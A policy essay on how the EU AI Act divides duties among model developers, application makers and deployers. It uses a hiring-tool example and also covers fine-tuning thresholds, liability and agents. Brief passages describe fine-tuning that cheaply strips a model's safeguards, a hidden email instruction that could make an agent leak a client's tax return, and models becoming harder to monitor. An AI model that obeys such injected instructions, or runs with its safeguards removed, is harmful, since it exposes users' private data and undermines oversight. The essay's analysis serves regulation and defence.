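The main argument for adaptation is that dangerous capabilities get cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 used. If the trend continues, a government that wants to control every model with a given capability will eventually have to supervise small companies and even individuals.

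GPT-3 is not dangerous by today's standards, and few organisations can build the most capable models. Bernardi and colleagues accept that governments may still be able to regulate whichever models are most advanced, and they present adaptation as an addition to such rules. Restricting the newest models can delay the spread of a dangerous capability, giving society time to prepare.

DNA screening works because many attackers would need a product from a fairly small industry, and suppliers can often recognise a dangerous order without inconveniencing most customers. Many other AI harms have no physical step that somebody can guard. Someone making a sexual deepfake at home needs only a photo and a downloaded model. Payment companies can put pressure on nudify apps, but not on someone who makes the images without paying for a service. Other harms involve no wrongdoer to stop, such as when a council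 chatbot gives a tenant the wrong deadline or a shared model misjudges the same borrower at ten banks.

Bernardi and colleagues' answer is to combine several weaker measures. Against AI-made election propaganda, for example, they suggest making interference a crime, checking that social media accounts belong to humans, labelling where content comes from, educating voters and, in extreme cases, rerunning the election. They make no claim about how well any of these would work, and some would be far more expensive than checking DNA orders. Their list shows that adaptation is possible without a single point of control, but it doesn't show that these measures would be enough.

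Adaptation can also shift burdens from AI developers to other people. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to make DNA screening compulsory. ChinaTalk notes that the burden would fall mainly on DNA suppliers. That seems reasonable here, because suppliers can prevent the harm cheaply and several of them want the rule. Asking schools, hospitals and victims to adapt to faults that a developer could have fixed would be less reasonable.

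Adaptation is also often slow. Screening has support from AI companies, DNA suppliers and members of both American parties, and scientists have known for more than 20 years that viruses can be rebuilt from synthetic DNA. Even so, the new American policy arrived 15 months late and covers only buyers with federal funding. Measures with less support and no obvious place to apply them will probably take longer.

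## The EU AI Act: separate duties for models and applications

The EU AI Act gives one set of duties to companies that develop general-purpose models and another to companies that build or use certain applications. It also tries to make the model developers give the other companies the information they need. The Act therefore depends much more on each company's role than DNA order screening does, since a DNA supplier can screen an order without knowing whether the customer used an AI model.

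### How a law about uses gained rules for models

The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, regulated AI by its use. It banned a few uses, classed others, such as sorting job applications, as high-risk, and left most of the rest alone. This suited software built for one purpose, but a general-purpose model has no particular use until somebody gives it one. Nearly all the duties would therefore have fallen on whoever turned the model into a high-risk product.

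EU governments had started drafting provisions on general-purpose AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but ChatGPT made the subject urgent. The European Parliament's June 2023 version of the Act put duties on the developers of foundation models. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The compromise reached in December put some transparency duties on the developers of all general-purpose models and additional safety duties on the developers of the most capable ones.

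The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the transparency duties exist because companies that build on a model need to understand it to put it into a product and meet their own obligations. The safety duties concern systemic risks. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control as examples.

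The Commission decides whether a model is covered mainly by how much computation was used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk. These are rough indicators, and a model that can do only a narrow set of tasks doesn't count as general-purpose, however much computation its training took. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained specifically to transcribe speech, so the maker of a medical scribe probably couldn't use the general-purpose rules to get information about a speech model like Whisper.

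The definition also leaves out models that a developer uses only for research and development before placing them on the market. That might exclude the internal model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. However, the Commission treats a model as on the market if its developer uses it internally for work that is essential to a product, so whether the exclusion applies would depend on what else OpenAI used the model for.

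### One hiring tool and three sets of duties

Suppose a start-up fine-tunes an American developer's large language model to rank applications for nursing jobs, then sells the tool to a public hospital in the EU. The original model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk.

Article 53 applies to the model's developer. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give separate documentation to companies that build on the model. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the developer had released a less capable model under a free and open-source licence, it might not have to provide either set of documentation. Because this model poses systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the developer to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious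 incidents, protect the model from theft, and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave.

Hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the start-up has the heaviest duties for the tool itself. It must manage the tool's risks, check its data for errors and bias, keep records, and show that the tool is accurate and secure. It must also design the tool so that people can oversee it. Before selling a hiring tool, the start-up must itself assess whether the tool meets these requirements.

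The hospital, as the deployer, must follow the start-up's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the tool, and tell applicants that it is using the tool. As a public body, it must also assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights before using it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. A rejected nurse can ask the hospital to explain what part the tool played in its decision.

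| Organisation | Main duties | Supervisor | Enforceable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Documentation, copyright policy and data summary, plus testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security for the most capable models | EU AI Office | 2 August 2026 |
| Start-up | Risk management, data checks, records, accuracy, security and human oversight | National authority | 2 December 2027 |
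| Hospital | Proper use, competent oversight, notice to applicants and a rights assessment | National authority | 2 December 2027 |

Different supervisors therefore oversee the model and the tool. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, enforces the rules on models. If the start-up's national authority needs information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to request it from the developer. The AI Office would supervise both the model and the hiring tool if the same company had made them.

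### When duties pass to someone else

Article 25 of the Act covers companies that change roles. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the text as amended in July 2026. The hospital would take over the start-up's duties if it sold the tool under its own name or modified it substantially. It would also take on the same duties for an ordinary office chatbot if it used the chatbot to rank job applicants, because that use would make the chatbot a high-risk system. A personnel manager might do this without realising that the hospital had become responsible for proving the chatbot accurate.

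When the duties pass to the hospital, the company that first sold the system has to help. The July amendment specified what this includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation detailed enough to assess compliance;
- known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, for example to run tests.

But the seller owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company could probably avoid this duty by adding a sentence to its terms of use. The exception is fair to a company that never wanted its product used for hiring, but it leaves the hospital with all the duties and little help.

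The start-up's own position depends on another part of the article, which requires a company that supplies something used in a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, access and help it will give. The amended text explicitly names AI models. During the negotiations, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that the Parliament's officials wanted these duties to cover developers of general-purpose models.

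The article doesn't specify what the agreement must contain beyond what the start-up needs to comply and what is generally considered the state of the art. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements. Without them, the start-up has to negotiate with a far larger company that may sell only on standard terms.

Suppliers of free and open-source components don't have to make written agreements, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The developer of an openly released general-purpose model might therefore be exempt from giving documentation to the start-up under Article 53, yet still have to sign an agreement with it under Article 25. That would be difficult if the start-up downloaded the weights, because the developer may not know that it exists.

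### The one-third test for modified models

The start-up also fine-tuned the model, so it may now have the model developer's duties as well. The Act doesn't say when this happens. The European Commission's guidelines say that a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

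Suppose the original model has 100 billion weights, and its developer trained it on 50 trillion tokens. A standard estimate of training computation multiplies these two numbers by six, which gives 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold is a third of that, or 10²⁵ FLOP. The start-up trained the model on 100,000 old job applications of about 1,000 tokens each, or 100 million tokens. By the same estimate, this took 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The start-up would have to do about 167,000 times as much training to reach the threshold.

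If the start-up can't reasonably find out or estimate how much computation the developer used, the Commission uses a standard figure instead. This is 10²⁵ FLOP (the threshold in the Act) if the original model poses systemic risk, and otherwise 10²³ FLOP (the Commission's own indicator of a general-purpose model). The start-up's threshold is then a third of the standard figure.

| What the modifier knows | Threshold for becoming the provider |
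|---|---|
| The original training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Only that the model poses systemic risk | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Only that it is another general-purpose model | About 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |

The fallback is usually stricter than the main test. A larger company that modified this model using 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would exceed the threshold only if it didn't know the original model's training compute. A modifier may therefore take on more duties because the original developer kept that figure secret.

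A company that becomes a provider in this way must document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties for the modified model. The Commission says few modifications currently reach the threshold and calls the test primarily forward-looking. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

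The test is simple enough for a small company to apply with a calculator. If everyone who fine-tunes a model had to take on the developer's duties, companies like the start-up would have much more paperwork, usually for little benefit. But computation is a poor measure of some of the most important changes to a model.

### Small changes can weaken safeguards

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reviews evidence that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards fairly cheaply while leaving most of its abilities intact. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken the safeguards. Small changes can also make a model more capable. In one study the paper cites, most post-training improvements raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original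 training.

A change that uses less than 1% of the original model's training compute falls well below the one-third threshold. The Commission could still rely on its broader principle, since removing safeguards might significantly change a model's systemic risk. But in its FAQ, the Commission tells companies that they become providers "specifically when" they exceed one third, so a modifier could reasonably conclude that anything smaller is exempt.

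Williams and colleagues wrote before the Commission settled on this test. They consider three approaches to risky modifications, and governments could combine these approaches.

Governments could directly regulate the people and companies that modify AI models, for example by making them register, test the modified model and repair any safeguards they have weakened. A regulator could then act against whoever made a dangerous change. But there are probably thousands of modifiers, from individuals to multinationals. Many couldn't afford to comply, and some wouldn't have enough access to the original model to find the problem.

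Alternatively, governments could make the original developers responsible for anticipating modifications. A developer could test what happens when somebody fine-tunes its model, check customers before letting them fine-tune it, and cut off those who misuse the service. This approach involves far fewer companies, and several developers say they already take some of these steps. However, many of these measures are impractical once a developer has released the weights. A developer worried about liability might also ban useful modifications, which would increase its power over the companies that depend on it.

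Governments could instead clarify how negligence law applies or publish voluntary guidance, without making new rules. This would be cheap and flexible, but someone who modifies a model carelessly could ignore the guidance, and people could bring a negligence claim only after the harm had occurred.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance and requiring regulated original developers to account for likely modifications. They would add duties for modifiers only if these measures proved insufficient. The duties would apply to anyone who modified a regulated model and either knowingly altered its safeguards significantly or had other reasons to believe the risk had become unacceptable. These modifiers would have to register, then show that the change was safe or that other measures controlled the risk.

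This seems a better way to choose whom to regulate than computation alone, because it would exempt nearly every hiring tool but cover anyone who deliberately removes safeguards, even with little computation. But a start-up that weakened a model's safeguards without suspecting it would fall outside the duties, so the original developer's tests and warnings would have to prevent such accidents. People who modify image models to produce sexual deepfakes often work anonymously and are unlikely to register. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of a modification causing harm, perhaps because investigators rarely establish which model someone used.

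### Rules for models now, rules for uses later

The Act's duties for models and applications start at different times. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The high-risk rules were also due to apply from August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them. National Law Review lists hiring, education and credit assessment among the uses that now have until 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as some medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

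For 16 months, the developer of the model behind the hiring tool can face fines under the Act for poor documentation, while the start-up has no duty under the Act to show that the tool ranks nurses accurately. Existing law still offers applicants some protection. Equality law forbids the hospital from discriminating whether or not it uses AI, and data protection law covers the applications it collects, but neither law requires the start-up to carry out the same tests before selling the tool. The ban on AI systems for making sexual deepfakes was not postponed in this way and has applied since 2 December 2026.

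The AI Office quickly began using its powers, sending its first formal requests for information in August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Some requests concerned safety, security and outside testing. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test a model itself.

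In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents. According to Uuk's newsletter, it wanted to know how many there had been, how they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The questions are sensible, but they came about four months after the attack on Hugging Face.

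The Future Society and two other organisations responded to the year's incidents with an open letter urging EU leaders to follow up the requests with the Act's full powers, including fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers say about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check what they say. Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that gives them a recognised way to show compliance, but Meta hasn't (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*), so it has to show compliance another way.

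### The company with the duty may lack the evidence

Starting with the models lets the start-up collect documentation from the developer before its own duties begin, though this documentation may not contain what the start-up needs.

A developer's test results are part of the technical documentation that authorities can request. The documentation for companies that build on the model covers the model's intended tasks, technical specifications, instructions for integration, and the type and origin of its training data. This documentation is also supposed to help them understand the model's limitations, but the FAQ's list of its contents doesn't include test results.

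Suppose the model tends to rate applications lower when they contain small mistakes in English, which would put nurses who trained abroad at a disadvantage. The developer may have noticed this in its tests. The start-up is legally required to check the tool for bias, but might know only that the model's training data came mostly from English-language websites. It could test the tool with applications that differ only in their English. This would probably reveal the bias, but not whether it came from the original model or from the old applications used in fine-tuning, so the start-up would not know how best to remove it.

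Longer supply chains make this worse. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) points out that a start-up may buy access to a model through a cloud company and have no contract with the model's developer. Or the start-up may build on another company's general-purpose product, and that company may itself lack full information about the model inside.

Schnurr prefers guidance based on general principles, with worked examples, to a fixed list of documents. He warns that suppliers might refuse to serve high-risk uses such as medicine if the duties seem uncertain or excessive. His concern is reasonable, although large suppliers have an interest in lighter duties, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or contributed to the project. A model developer with many thousands of customers can't write a separate safety file for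 each one, but it could publish the same error rates and known weaknesses for all of them with little extra work.

The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission has opened a channel for companies to report suspected violations by the developers of models they build on. A start-up can now use it to complain if it doesn't receive the required documentation, though some companies may hesitate to report a supplier they can't easily replace.

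### Agents and the services they use

The Act has no separate category for AI agents. The general-purpose rules cover the model behind an agent, and the high-risk rules apply if someone uses the agent for a listed purpose such as hiring. Reading and answering an accountancy firm's email is probably not a listed purpose, even though an instruction hidden in an email could make the agent leak a client's tax return.

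Suppose the start-up turns its hiring tool into an agent that looks up each applicant's previous employers on the web. The results could affect the ranking, so the search engine becomes one of the tool's suppliers. Article 25 appears to require a written agreement, since a free website is not the same as open-source software. But Schnurr notes that the search company may not know that a high-risk system is using its service, because the agent connects to it only while running. A written agreement with every website an agent might visit is unworkable. It would be more realistic to require the start-up to restrict the agent to a few sources that the start-up has tested.

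Products that combine several agents are harder still. One agent might summarise applications, another check qualifications and a third produce the ranking, each using a different model. Schnurr observes that the agents' interaction can create risks that none of the models has alone, so somebody has to assess the whole product. The Act requires that assessment only for high-risk uses. On 16 November, its Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, discussed agents as a possible topic for future advice.

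### Which upstream measures experts favour

The Act's duties for model developers are based on the assumption that upstream work can reduce large-scale risks. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts how well 27 upstream measures would work against four dangers: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. For each measure, the table gives the lowest and highest share of experts, across the four dangers, who agreed that it would be effective.

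| Measure by the model developer | Experts who agreed |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70% to 91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70% to 86% |
| Independent audits before release | 62% to 87% |
| Outside review of the developer's testing methods | 63% to 83% |
| Protecting whistleblowers | 66% to 75% |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | 51% to 84% |

The measures the experts favoured only partly match the Act's requirements. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks and report incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, but it doesn't itself require independent audits. The survey described a broader reporting system, in which developers would also share near-misses and security threats with others who needed to know. Through that system, a hospital might learn of a fault that it would never hear about through the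 Act's reporting rules.

The experts gave opinions about the measures, and had to assume that the law required each one, that developers carried it out well and that competent regulators oversaw it. Those assumptions are generous, given how recently the AI Office started enforcing the rules. Only 7.9% of the experts worked in industry. The survey also asked only about measures taken by developers of large models, so it can't show whether an independent audit of the model would protect applicants better than an audit of the hiring tool. The agreement on incident reporting is still encouraging, because the same reports can help model developers, application developers and deployers.

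### Compensation after the harm

The AI Act is mainly about preventing harm, and its fines don't go to victims. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation when someone was at fault. It gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example of such harm. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, because it saw no prospect of agreement.

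The revised Product Liability Directive remains in place, and member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and doesn't require victims to prove that anyone was careless. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume that a product was defective if the company refuses or if the technology makes the defect too difficult to prove.

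If an AI teddy bear told a child in the EU where to find matches and the child was burned, the parents could use these rules against the toymaker or, if it was based abroad, the bear's importer. They might also have a claim against the model's developer, but would have to prove that the model itself was defective. The evidence rules would help them find out which model the bear used, which even journalists struggled to do with FoloToy's bear.

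The directive would do very little for a nurse whom the hiring tool wrongly ranked last. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data, but not lost wages or discrimination on their own. She could sue the hospital under equality law, but the start-up and the model developer would hold the evidence about the tool. The AI Liability Directive was supposed to help with this problem.

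The debate has continued since the withdrawal. In July 2025, a study by the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee recommended strict liability for high-risk AI systems, so that victims wouldn't have to prove fault. That would help the nurse if the law also covered lost earnings, but she would still have to show that the hospital would have hired her if not for the tool's ranking.
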